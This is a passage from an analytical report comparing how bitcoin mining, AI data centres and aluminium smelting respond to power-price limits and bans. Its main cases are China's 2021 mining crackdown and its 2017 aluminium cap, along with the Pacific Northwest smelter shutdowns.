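At the same electricity prices, AI companies would shut down much less often than miners. At $1 per kilowatt-hour, nearly every miner would stop, but an AI data centre earning $1.20 per kilowatt-hour would keep running. At $5, the data centre would also save money by stopping, provided its contracts with customers allowed it.

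In 2025 Texas added compulsory cuts through Senate Bill 6, which applies to loads of 75 MW or more, with some exceptions for critical industries. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that allows their power to be cut on the grid operator's orders during an emergency, when the operator would otherwise have to black out more homes and businesses. The operator can also order some sites to switch to their backup generators, and a data centre with enough generators could keep computing without the grid. The law also created a separate programme that pays large users to reduce demand before an emergency.

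### Output lost over a year

The table gives the most that each limit could cost a site that would otherwise run at full load all year.

| Limit | Time off | Loss of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ban of summer 2021, for miners who obeyed | 119 days | 33% |
| Kazakhstan's cut-off of January 2022, as first ordered | 8 days | 2% |
| The same cut-off with its extension, counted from the date miners gave | about 3 weeks | 6% |
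| Québec's cuts to 5% of peak draw | 300 hours | 3.3% |
| Senate Bill 6, in a crisis as long as the Texas blackouts of February 2021 | about 70 hours | 0.8% |
| British Columbia's freeze, for existing mines | none | 0% |

Only the Iranian shutdowns cut a large part of the year's operating time from mines that stayed in business, although Kazakhstan's month of rationing in autumn 2021 would have cut another 8%. British Columbia's restrictions affected only mines that had not yet been built.

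None of these limits strictly shifted bitcoin mining to other hours, because a mine that already runs day and night has no spare hours in which to catch up. When it shuts down, its owner loses the coins it would have mined, and after the next difficulty adjustment miners elsewhere collect them. Kazakhstan's surplus rule confines mining on grid power to certain hours, but the machines can't make up for idle time.

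An AI data centre has more spare capacity to catch up on lost work. In Epoch AI's model, average power use is 71% of the maximum, so a site that loses 3% of its hours could probably do some of the work later. A training run can save its progress, stop for an afternoon and resume in the evening. People using a chatbot won't wait that long, but the company can send their requests to a data centre on another grid. Limits like those in Québec and Texas would therefore delay or move much of the AI work they interrupted, and might hardly reduce the total done over a year.

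## Mining bans and how fast the machines moved

In May 2021, when China had nearly half of the world's bitcoin mining capacity, its government ordered a crackdown on mining. The network's computing power roughly halved within six weeks but was almost back to its old level by the end of the year. No other government has closed so much computing so quickly, so the episode is the best available evidence on how much of a banned industry moves abroad and how long the move takes.

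### How China shut its mines

China's first national order against bitcoin mining came on 21 May 2021, when Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the committee that oversees the country's financial stability. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), deals mostly with monetary policy, small businesses and the exchange rate. The call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" is part of one sentence, at the end of a list of financial risks, and has no deadline or penalty. But the committee belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, which had never targeted mining companies before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Three days after the meeting, Lau (2021) reported in *Crypto miners pull out of China as Beijing intensifies its crypto crackdown* that miners were already leaving.

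Provincial and local governments did the actual closing. Inner Mongolia had announced in March that it would shut its mines. In May it opened a platform where the public could report hidden ones, then proposed tough penalties for companies involved in mining, as Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) described. On 9 June a prefecture in Xinjiang ordered the mines in a large industrial park to stop. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days, although its season of surplus hydropower was just starting. Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week of June, according to Mellor (2021), in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*

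The big mines were easy to find, and provincial officials could instruct the companies that supplied their power to disconnect them. Nobody had to seize the machines or take their owners to court. Once disconnected, a mine's owner had a warehouse full of idle equipment and a strong reason to ship it abroad.

The detailed national rules came three months after most of the large mines had closed. On 24 September, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and ten other authorities published a notice that banned new mines immediately and ordered existing ones to wind down. It also barred power generators from supplying miners and cut off public financial support, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Beijing would include the ban on new mines in its assessments of how well local governments were saving energy. This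 gave local officials, some of whom had courted miners with cheap power, a personal reason to enforce it.

During the wind-down, the remaining mines had to pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan (4.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and provinces could charge more. The national rate would not have closed many of them. Bitcoin was trading at about $43,000, and miners were sharing 900 new coins a day across a network of 137 EH/s. At those levels, a machine that used 30 joules per terahash earned about 39 cents per kilowatt-hour. Inner Mongolia's surcharge of 1 yuan (15 cents) would still have left a profit for a mine that paid ordinary commercial rates. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan (31 cents) brought the total price to about 42 cents, which made the machine unprofitable. In a boom, a surcharge had to be several times the normal power price to shut down a mine, which a utility could do by disconnecting it.

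Officials kept adding to the ban. In October the planning agency moved to list mining among the industries China intends to phase out (Global Times, *China's top economic planner to list cryptocurrency mining as abandoned industry*, 2021). In November it said it would focus on industrial-scale mining and mining by state-owned organisations (Ouyang, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, 2021). In 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told the city's data-centre operators to sign a pledge not to mine, and threatened those who broke it with higher power prices and a mark on their official credit record.

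Chinese courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. One court dismissed a company's claim for 5.3 million yuan over income it lost when power cuts stopped its machines, ruling that the hosting agreement violated public order. After rulings like this, a miner who rented space had little protection if the host stopped supplying power.

### What Beijing wanted

The May statement treated mining as a financial risk. The People's Bank of China's companion to the September mining notice, the *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, blamed cryptocurrency trading for fraud, gambling and money laundering. The mining notice instead cited mining's high power use, high carbon emissions and small contribution to the economy.

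Coal was a more immediate concern. Officials had concluded that demand from crypto miners was encouraging illegal coal extraction, which was killing people and undermining President Xi Jinping's climate goals, according to *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report in Fortune. The research firm Rystad Energy estimated that Chinese crypto miners used 86 TWh in 2020, 63% of it from coal. This was only about 1.1% of China's electricity demand, but a few provinces supplied most of the miners' power.

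China could achieve most of these aims if the machines simply left the country. Only the climate goal depended on where they went next.

### The fall and recovery

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes the most widely used figures on the migration. Its *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network's hash rate bottomed at 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021 and reached 193.64 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, 177 days later on 21 December. In February 2022 the network set a new record of 248.11 EH/s.

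These single-day figures are noisy. Analysts infer the hash rate from how many blocks miners find, and luck typically moves that count by about 8% on a normal day, or about 12% when miners find only half as many blocks as usual. The lowest daily figure in a bad month therefore probably reflects some bad luck as well as a lower hash rate.

Cambridge's figures for individual countries are monthly averages, so they can't be compared with the daily low. The network averaged about 120 EH/s over June, twice the low of 27 June, partly because many mines were still running early in the month. The monthly average rose by 56% from June to January 2022, but comparing January's average with the 27 June low would make it look as if the network had more than tripled.

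Mining difficulty, another measure of the recovery, took 253 days to regain its earlier peak. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) estimates that the network initially fell 38% in June, then rebounded 20% over July and August.

If the network lost 38% of its capacity at once and recovered steadily over 177 days, the ban prevented about 34 days' worth of mining at the pre-ban rate, an average loss of 19% over that period. The true loss was larger, because the network would probably have grown without the ban.

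Shipping took only a small part of this time. Ibañez and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sang and colleagues in which relocating the machines took at most 55 days. The rest of the delay must have come largely from finding buildings abroad with enough power. For example, Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October, then fell when the country ran short of electricity.

### How much of the recovery was migration

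The figures support only part of the usual account, in which China had three-quarters of the world's mining and banned it, and the machines reappeared in America.

China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling for a year and a half before the ban. It dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Those data end a month before the crackdown began, although Mellor treated the drop to 46% as an early result of it.

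Cambridge then recorded no mining in China in July and August 2021, followed by 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22% of the network. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge's explanation is that many had kept running all summer and hidden their locations.

Miners can easily hide their location from Cambridge's map, which uses location data from four mining pools with about 37% of the network's hash rate. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a German server appears to be in Germany. In August, the map showed about 11 EH/s in Germany and Ireland, where Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining. Three of the four pools were founded in China, so the sample may overstate China's share when miners there aren't hiding their location.

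The September figures fit this explanation. China's recorded hash rate rose by 30.5 EH/s that month, but the whole network's rose by only about 16 EH/s, so the other countries' combined total fell by about 14.5 EH/s during a recovery. Some of that drop was probably Chinese mining that had previously been counted elsewhere.

The next table compares monthly averages in EH/s. Where Cambridge gives only a country's share, the figure is that share multiplied by the network total.

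| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.7 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
| China, as recorded | 0 | 39.6 | +39.6 |
| Kazakhstan | 21.9 | 24.8 | +2.9 |
| Russia | 13.6 | 8.7 | −4.8 |
| Canada | 11.5 | 12.2 | +0.6 |
| Iran | 3.8 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| All others | 27.3 | 31.1 | +3.8 |
| Whole network | 120.7 | 187.6 | +66.8 |

China accounts for more of the recorded increase than the United States does, even though mining was illegal in China. Much of China's apparent gain was mining that had never stopped.

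American mining was also growing quickly before any Chinese machines could have arrived. It rose from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 in June, an increase of 66% in five months. It rose by another 66% in the five months from August to January 2022. It grew fastest between June and August, by 63% in two months.

If American mining had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 53 EH/s by January 2022, but it reached 70.97 EH/s. By this estimate, the ban accounts for about 18 of the 45 EH/s the United States added after June, and ordinary growth, including new machines, accounts for the rest. The true split could be quite different. Bitcoin's price rose strongly that autumn, which would have encouraged American miners to expand anyway, and manufacturers could sell them machines that might otherwise have gone to China.

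If the network was about as large in April 2021 as it had been in January, China's 46% share came to roughly 69 EH/s. By January 2022 Cambridge recorded 40 EH/s there, a drop of about 29. The extra American growth of 18 EH/s and Kazakhstan's gain of about 13 since April add up to 31. The match is probably partly luck, since Kazakhstan was also growing before the ban. Still, the figures suggest that the capacity China lost had reopened abroad within about eight months, and that more than half of Chinese mining had either stayed or come back.

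### Comparing bitcoin with Ethereum

A bitcoin miner who loses a site has to move the machines, sell them to another miner or leave them idle. In 2021, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was mostly mined on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can also run video games and AI. Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, used China's mining ban to test whether flexible hardware helps a network recover.

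They used entropy to measure how evenly the participants in each network shared the work of producing blocks. If n participants each produce the same number of blocks, the entropy is log₂ n bits. Bitcoin's entropy averaged about 3.69 bits before the ban, equivalent to 13 equal participants. The ban lowered Bitcoin's entropy by about 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum's, to the equivalent of 11 participants. Ethereum's entropy fell little or not at all. The effect on Bitcoin lasted more than 180 days.

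Ju and colleagues conclude that flexible hardware probably helped Ethereum recover, but Ethereum also had less to recover from. They estimate that China hosted about 75% of bitcoin mining and 25% of Ethereum mining, though Cambridge put the bitcoin figure at 46% just before the ban. Bitcoin's hash rate fell 51.1% from its peak, and Ethereum's fell 25.8%.

They try to adjust for this difference, but the adjustment can't work with only two blockchains. Each has a single exposure value, 0.511 for bitcoin and 0.258 for Ethereum, so the exposure variable only distinguishes the two, which the model already does. In the published estimates, the adjusted effect of the ban is −0.201 bits and the coefficient on exposure is −0.032. Multiplying that coefficient by the 0.253 gap in exposure and adding −0.201 gives −0.209, exactly the unadjusted result, so the regression has split the difference into two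 parts without explaining it.

Many of the study's participants are mining pools, whose members can be anywhere, so the study can't show where the machines went. It is more useful for timing. Bitcoin took over six months to recover on this measure, which is close to the hash rate's recovery time.

### Emissions after the ban

China's ban closed coal-powered mines in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and hydro-powered mines in Sichuan. Rystad Energy estimated that ending Chinese mining would cut China's emissions by 57 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as Portugal emits. The effect on global emissions depended on what powered the machines next, and Kazakhstan, where some of the machines went, got 87% of its electricity from fossil fuels.

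Alex de Vries, who tracks bitcoin's energy use, warned in July 2021 that the network was losing a large source of clean power. He and three co-authors later estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (2022) that the renewable share of bitcoin's electricity fell from about 42% in 2020 to 25% in August 2021. They estimated that emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 17%, from 478 to 558 grams of carbon dioxide.

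The August 2021 figure may be too high, because Cambridge's map showed no mining in China that month. If a fifth of the network was in fact still there, with the same emissions intensity as the 2020 average, the figure would fall from 558 to 542 grams per kilowatt-hour, still 13% above 2020. The ban therefore probably did make bitcoin's electricity dirtier, though by somewhat less than the estimate. For a few months, the mines that were switched off offset this by reducing electricity use.

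Whether a ban raises or lowers emissions depends heavily on where the miners go. Before the Chinese ban, Sang and colleagues estimated that it would cut emissions by 0.2% if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, but raise them by 4.4% if they chose destinations by power prices and shipping costs. Ibañez and colleagues used the first assumption to model bans around the world as of 2024:

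| Place that bans mining | Change in bitcoin's yearly emissions, million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Canada | +2.5 |
| Sichuan | +1.7 |
| New York State | +1.5 |
| United States as a whole | +0.3 |
| China as a whole | −2.1 |
| Xinjiang | −3.1 |
| Kazakhstan | −3.4 |

The effects roughly halve if the ban stops only half the mining. Canada's increase would be 5.6% of the network's total, and Kazakhstan's reduction would be 7.6%.

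The reduction for China does not necessarily conflict with the increase that de Vries and his co-authors found in 2021. Many of the miners who left China that year went to Kazakhstan, whereas in the model most go elsewhere. Sichuan also closed its mines at the start of the rainy season, when hydropower's share of Chinese mining would normally have been rising. The two studies also differ on how dirty bitcoin's electricity is, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. The figures from Ibañez and colleagues imply an average of about 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, far below the other study's 558, partly because they include off-grid mines that run on renewable power or waste gas.

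### The mining that stayed in China

China had 21% of the network in January 2022, seven months after the mass closures. Cambridge had published no newer map by 2024, so later figures come from Hashrate Index, a service of the mining technology company Luxor. Hashrate Index combines pool data with information on machine sales and the software miners install (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Because the methods differ, the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

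China had about 14.1% of Bitcoin's hashrate in late 2025, or 145 EH/s, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported in November 2025 that CryptoQuant, another data firm, put China's share at 15% to 20%. Sales of new machines also pointed to a revival. The manufacturer Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

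The miners Reuters interviewed were there for surplus power, as before the ban. One in Xinjiang said that the region had power it couldn't send elsewhere and that new mines were under construction. A source at a mining-machine maker pointed to local governments that had built too many data centres and were short of money. An empty data centre is a good place to hide a mine because it already has power and cooling.

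Cambridge had attributed underground mining largely to small, scattered sites and off-grid power. Those can't easily explain 145 EH/s, which would take about 725,000 machines running at 200 TH/s and drawing 3.5 kW each, or about 2.5 GW in total. Some local officials or power companies very likely know about the larger sites and tolerate them.

Beijing hasn't given up on the ban. Rumours of police raids in Xinjiang were circulating in October 2025, according to Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). Late that year the central bank met other authorities, including the police and the planning agency, to renew the campaign against cryptocurrency trading (People’s Bank of China, *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*). Enforcement in Xinjiang in December took about 13% of China's mining capacity offline, according to Philpot's second-quarter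 *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

According to Philpot's third-quarter update, the most recent, China has 12.2% of the network, or about 115 EH/s, which ranks it third behind the United States and Russia. The American total fell by 30 EH/s in the three months to June 2026 without any national ban, a larger drop than the Xinjiang closures caused. Low bitcoin prices made older machines unprofitable, and some companies converted their sites to AI.

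China's mining ban looks much more successful measured by electricity than by computing power. China's 115 EH/s is nearly as much computing power as all the world's miners had in August 2021, so by that measure the ban has failed. But at 20 to 30 joules per terahash, 115 EH/s needs 20 to 30 TWh a year, about a quarter to a third of Rystad's figure for Chinese mining in 2020. More efficient machines explain some of that fall, but miners elsewhere used the same improvements to expand, and China's share of the network has dropped by almost three-quarters since April 2021.

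### Regional bans in Russia and police raids in Malaysia

Russia legalised mining in 2024 but bans it in regions where power is short. Business FM's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* reported in August 2026 that the bans would extend to the Moscow region and part of the Kursk region for six years. Earlier bans covered southern Irkutsk, Buryatia, Zabaykalsky and much of the North Caucasus, including Dagestan and Chechnya.

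Miners facing a regional ban can move elsewhere in the country. Hashrate Index estimated Russian mining at 160 EH/s in late 2025 and 162 EH/s in June 2026, and Russia's share of the shrinking network rose from 15.5% to 17.2%. The earlier bans don't seem to have driven the industry abroad, but their purpose was to protect certain grids, and we can't tell from national totals whether they relieved those grids. The June figure predates the Moscow ban.

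Mining is legal in Malaysia, but the authorities crack down on miners who steal electricity. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs* (2026), the deputy home minister told parliament that police and the national utility had seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and arrested 629 people between 2022 and May 2026. Police have crushed some of the machines with a steamroller. The energy ministry linked about 14,000 illegal sites to $1.1 billion in power losses over five years, an average of nearly $80,000 per site.

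Police seized about 25 machines per raid on average and arrested one person for every 120 machines seized. A miner who pays nothing for power can make money with old equipment that nobody else wants, so he loses little if it is seized. The utility detected 610 cases of power theft for mining in 2018 and 2,397 in 2024. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

Malaysia's mining capacity was around 5.5 EH/s in August 2021 by Cambridge's figures and about 6 EH/s in mid-2026 by Hashrate Index's. At 100 TH/s each, the seized machines would total about 7.6 EH/s, more than the current estimate for the whole country. Either miners replaced much of what they lost, or the estimate misses a lot of hidden mining. The raids may still have held the industry back, since the global network grew nearly eightfold over the same period.

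Venezuela's ban has a different loophole. The government reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, during a power shortage, yet the country's estimated hash rate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s. An expert on Venezuelan mining told Hashrate Index that the state runs most of the mining there, using power that the national grid can't absorb, while the police pursue private miners who use household electricity.

### New York's narrower law

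In November 2022 New York became the first American state to restrict bitcoin mining by law. The law applied only to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied a mine directly rather than through the public grid. For two years the state could not issue new air permits to these plants, or renew existing permits if the plant would use more electricity for mining. The law also required a study of mining's environmental effects.

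Lawmakers particularly had in mind a former coal plant on Seneca Lake that the company Greenidge had reopened, converted to natural gas and filled with bitcoin machines. The law did not close the plant, which kept mining while Greenidge fought the state's separate decision not to renew its permit. Mines that bought power from the grid, such as Coinmint's in the former Massena smelter, could also keep operating and expand.

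New York had almost a tenth of American bitcoin mining at the end of 2021, or nearly 4% of the world's. Because the law let existing mines keep running, it didn't cause hash rate to drop suddenly or miners to rush to move their machines. Ethiopia similarly stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025 but honoured the old ones. A year later it still had about 23 EH/s, down from a peak of 27.5 EH/s, and miners in most other countries were also cutting back during that decline.

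The narrow design also made sense for the climate. In the model by Ibañez and colleagues, a ban on all mining in New York would raise bitcoin's emissions, because the state's grid is fairly clean and many miners would move to places with dirtier electricity. But they put emissions from gas-fired power at 490 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 300 for the bitcoin network. Stopping a new gas-powered mine would therefore reduce emissions even if a miner elsewhere replaced it, as long as that miner's electricity was no dirtier than the network average. The restriction expired in November 2024, before the state's 2026 order on data centres.

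## Aluminium smelting, an older industry that follows cheap power

Bitcoin miners could leave China within months because their machines fit on a lorry. Aluminium smelters can't move that quickly, because they fill buildings up to a kilometre long and normally run for decades. Yet smelting has also shifted around the world towards places with cheap electricity, so it shows how an industry responds when it depends heavily on the price of power but can't easily move. China uses about 600 TWh a year to smelt aluminium, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

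### What a smelter can afford to pay

A smelter dissolves alumina, a white powder refined from bauxite ore, in cells of molten salt at about 960°C. A strong electric current then separates the aluminium from the oxygen. Making one tonne of aluminium takes 14 to 15 megawatt-hours of electricity (Moezbar and Hasan, 2026, *Indonesia's aluminium downstream*), more than an average American household uses in a year. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the contents of the cells start to solidify, and restarting them can take months. A smelter therefore can't run only when power is cheap, and its owner will often accept losses for a while rather than stop.

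A smelter planned at Mempawah in Indonesia should cost $2.4 billion, or $4,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, and the state investment fund behind it wants power at four to five cents per kilowatt-hour. Alumina cost $310 a tonne in April 2026, according to Liau and Tian (2026). The estimate below assumes $600 for operating costs other than power and alumina, and a yearly charge of 10% of the construction cost.

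| Item | Cost per tonne of aluminium |
|---|---|
| Electricity, 14.5 MWh at five cents per kWh | $725 |
| Alumina, about 1.9 tonnes | $590 |
| Carbon, labour and upkeep (assumed) | $600 |
| The plant itself | $400 |
| Total | $2,315 |

Electricity makes up 31% of the smelter's total costs, near the bottom of the 30% to 40% range that the industry usually quotes. That share is lower than a bitcoin miner's but more than four times an AI data centre's 7%. A one-cent surcharge would raise the smelter's costs by about 6%.

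A smelter's break-even power price depends on the price of aluminium, just as a bitcoin miner's depends on the price of bitcoin. Once the plant is built, its owner needs to cover only the first three items. With aluminium at $2,000 a tonne, the smelter could pay up to 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $3,400, roughly the price in September 2026 after war had damaged smelters in the Gulf, it could pay about 15 cents. These thresholds are approximate because alumina often becomes more expensive when aluminium does.

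### Japan after the oil shocks

Japan built most of its smelters when oil was cheap, and many of them ran on oil-fired electricity. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again after 1979. Smelting capacity still grew for several years after the first increase, because companies finished the plants they had already started. It peaked at about 1.64 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s.

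Capacity then fell to about 35,000 tonnes by the late 1980s, a drop of 98% in around ten years. The government and the companies had planned a smaller decline, first to 1.1 million tonnes, then to 700,000, then to 350,000. The one smelter left, at Kambara, had its own hydroelectric plants and ran until 2014.

Japanese manufacturers still needed aluminium, so they imported it, partly from smelters that Japanese companies had helped to pay for. The best known is Asahan in Sumatra. Indonesia asked Japan in August 1972 to finance a smelter and its hydroelectric dams as one package, according to the United Nations University. That was more than a year before the first oil shock, so the shocks sped up a search for cheap power that had already begun. Asahan produced its first metal in 1982 and could make about 225,000 tonnes a year, equal to 14% of Japan's peak capacity.

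Japanese companies also invested in Brazil, Australia, Canada and Venezuela. Sumitomo Chemical owned 20.64% of New Zealand's only smelter, according to Argus' *Rio Tinto to close New Zealand aluminium operations* (2020). Sumitomo agreed in May 2024 to sell its shares in two overseas smelting companies and later gave up its small stake in the Brazilian venture, according to AlCircle's *Major exit*.

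Japan lost nearly all its aluminium smelting over about ten years, without any ban, whereas the bitcoin network recovered from China's ban in about six months. Smelting moved more slowly partly because a smelter's owner can keep running an expensive plant until it needs major repairs, and partly because a replacement smelter often needs a new dam or power station.

### Paying the Pacific Northwest's smelters to stop

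The dams on the Columbia River once produced far more power than the American Pacific Northwest could use. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' power, offered the surplus to aluminium companies at very low prices. The price rose from 0.25 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1978 to 2.5 cents by 1984, largely because of cost overruns on nuclear plants, according to Hanners's (2020) history of a Montana smelter.

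Most of the region's smelters survived that tenfold increase because 2.5 cents was still fairly cheap. On the Gulf Coast, where rising gas prices raised the price of power to four cents, four of the five smelters had closed for good by 1987. The size of the increase therefore mattered less than whether smelters could afford the new price.

By 2000 the Northwest had ten smelters with a combined capacity of about 1.6 million tonnes a year. That year a drought reduced hydropower just as California's newly deregulated electricity market was breaking down. In December the wholesale price of electricity reached $1 per kilowatt-hour, while the smelters' managers put their break-even price at about three cents.

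Some smelters had contracts that let them resell their power. Columbia Falls in Montana was buying 165 MW at about 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and reselling it for 20 times as much, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Aluminum makers' business plan*. At that resale price, the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminium was worth about $7,800, while the metal sold for around $1,550. After paying Bonneville $60 million, the company expected to earn $120 million without producing anything.

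Norsk Hydro cut its smelter's output from 105,000 tonnes a year to about 27,000 and sold the unused power back to Bonneville, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Northwest aluminum smelters curtail production to sell electricity instead of aluminum* (2000) reported. The company expected the cut to last nine months. By the end of the crisis's first year, eight smelters had reduced production, idling more than 900,000 tons of capacity, according to Hanners (2024).

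Bonneville then began paying smelters to stay shut. In March 2001 it bought back 420 MW from a smelter at Longview, Washington, for less than half the market price, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back 420 Mw from smelter* (2001). By June it was paying another owner two cents per kilowatt-hour, part of which covered idle workers' full wages, according to GlobeSt's *Smelter owner agrees to stay offline* (2001). For a plant the size of Columbia Falls, that rate would come to about $29 million a year.

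These payments probably didn't cause the shutdowns. When Columbia Falls made its own deal in May, a Bonneville spokesman said the plant's power bill would have forced it to close anyway, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BPA buys back power from another aluminum company* (2001). The payments did keep workers on the payroll and spare Bonneville from buying power at the crisis price.

Seven of the ten smelters, with well over half of the region's capacity, never reopened for long. Of the other three, Columbia Falls ran again until 2009, Wenatchee until the end of 2015 and Ferndale until 2020. When the crisis ended, wholesale power settled at three to four cents per kilowatt-hour, which was at or above the smelters' break-even price. The smelters could no longer rely on cheap federal power either. According to the Bonneville Power Administration, its contracts with big industrial customers,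 mostly smelters, exceeded 3,000 MW before 1995 and fell to 2,000 MW that year. Bonneville offered less again from 2001. Electricity Forum's *Intalco will struggle with new power deal* reported that Bonneville's other customers wanted the power and objected to subsidising the smelters.

A similar shock hit Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine. Smelters there idled more than 900,000 tonnes of production in under a year, according to an industry estimate in Fastmarkets' *Why history provides a cautionary tale for aluminium*. Idle smelters, unlike demolished ones, can restart if their owners have maintained them and the metal price rises enough. Alcoa restarted capacity in Europe, Australia and Brazil when the Gulf lost smelters in 2026 and prices rose. The head of a metals trading firm therefore went too far in saying that "once aluminium smelting capacity is gone, it's not coming back", as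 quoted in SMM's *Some Aluminium Capacity in Europe May Be Gone Forever*.

### China's surcharges and the cap of 2017

China made 3.4 million tonnes of aluminium in 2001 and 17.8 million in 2010. The central government first tried to slow this growth in 2003, with little success, according to AlCircle's *Special review for National Day* (2025). From 2004 the government charged inefficient smelters more for electricity, and in 2014 it tied the surcharge to how much power each smelter used per tonne.

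The version that began in 2022 set a threshold of 13,650 kilowatt-hours per tonne. For every 20 kilowatt-hours above it, a smelter paid another 0.01 yuan on each kilowatt-hour it used. A plant that needed 13,850 was 200 kilowatt-hours over the threshold, so it paid an extra 0.10 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 1,385 yuan ($205) per tonne. Cutting consumption by 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne would save its owner perhaps 10 yuan per tonne on electricity and nearly 140 on the surcharge, which was a strong reason to replace old pots.

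The surcharge gave no reason to build fewer new smelters, because modern ones were efficient enough to avoid it. Aluminium output rose from 25 to 36 million tonnes between 2013 and 2017.

In 2017 the Chinese government turned to a quantity limit and capped the country's smelting capacity at about 45 million tonnes a year (AlCircle gives 45.5 million). That year officials stopped 5.37 million tonnes of capacity they classed as illegal and 6.19 million as non-compliant, according to Reuters (2026). Since then, anyone who wants to build a smelter has had to close an old one of the same size.

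The cap of 45 million tonnes a year has held to within 4%. In August 2026 Chinese smelters were running at 99.7% of an effective capacity of 45.26 million tonnes, according to an estimate quoted by Reuters. Output has edged past 45 million because operators have learned to get a little more from each plant. Official figures show 38.85 million tonnes in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026), a pace of about 46.6 million a year. The International Aluminium Institute counts only 37.7 million for the same months, according to Металлургический бюллетень's *IAI* (2026), a pace of 45.3 million.

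But the cap took a long time to stop growth. China made 36 million tonnes in 2017, so its smelters could expand by about a quarter before they reached the limit, and output didn't pass 45 million until 2025. A quota set well above current use does little at first, though this one did stop a rush of new construction that had been adding about 10% a year.

### The move to Yunnan

The cap let companies swap old capacity for new, so the government could also use it to steer the industry. Most smelting was in northern provinces such as Shandong and Henan and ran on coal. National plans called for moving some of it to places with cleaner power, especially Yunnan, a southern province with large dams. Yunnan's capacity grew from less than 2 million tonnes in 2017 to more than 5 million by 2022. China Hongqiao, one of the world's largest producers, announced in 2019 that it would move about 2 million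 tonnes there from Shandong.

Yunnan had attracted smelters with power at about 0.25 yuan (four US cents) per kilowatt-hour. In 2021 national planners banned discounts for the industry, and the province withdrew the offer. By then, companies had spent billions of yuan on plants they couldn't move.

The power also proved unreliable. Yunnan's rivers run low in winter and spring, and the province had promised electricity to other industries and to the coast. It first ordered smelters to cut back in May 2021. More cuts followed in September 2022, and by February 2023 they had reached around 40% at many plants. The province let smelters restart that summer, then ordered new cuts of 9% to 40% in November, which idled more than a million tonnes of capacity.

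Bitcoin miners had dealt with the same dry season by trucking their machines north, but smelter owners had to shut down pots and restart them months later. Some companies now prefer other regions. Argus reported that Yidian, a producer in Henan, is replacing its capacity there with a new smelter in Inner Mongolia.

### How much moved abroad

Chinese companies that can't expand at home have started building in other countries, mainly Indonesia. About three-quarters of the alumina and aluminium projects there have Chinese backing. Tsingshan, a Chinese metals group, already had nickel plants with their own power stations in Indonesia, so it could quickly add smelters beside them.

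Chinese-backed smelters in Indonesia still produce little aluminium compared with those in China. In its *Viewpoint*, the commodity price agency Argus forecast 2026 output for each Indonesian smelter. Its forecasts for the four backed by Tsingshan add up to 980,000 tonnes, and a fifth, in which a Chinese company holds a minority stake, brings the total to 1.26 million. These totals are 2% to 3% of what China makes at home, nine years after the cap.

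Indonesia may add much more capacity. Moezbar and Hasan count 5.5 million tonnes under construction and nearly 8 million announced, which would bring the country to 14.5 million tonnes by 2030. Liau and Tian report that market sources expect 7.6 million within two years. SMM's *Indonesia's Aluminum Industry Expansion Hinges on Reliable Electricity Supply* projected at most 3.13 million by 2028. SMM's figure looks safer, because the projects would need 18.5 GW of power and developers have identified sources for only 14.5 GW.

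Power is already scarce enough that companies must choose how to use it. Tsingshan reportedly cut nickel production at one Indonesian industrial park to free electricity for aluminium when the aluminium price rose.

Nearly all of this new capacity will run on coal power. Ten of the 11 alumina and aluminium plants now operating in Indonesia have their own coal power stations. The exception is Asahan, the smelter Japan financed, which still uses hydropower. China adopted its cap partly to reduce carbon emissions, and some of that reduction will be lost if companies build coal-powered smelters abroad instead.

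Old equipment sometimes moves too. According to Reuters, a Chinese group built the first 120,000 tonnes of capacity at a smelter in Angola with machinery from China, probably from a plant that had closed under the swap rule.

### What the statistics show about energy prices and location

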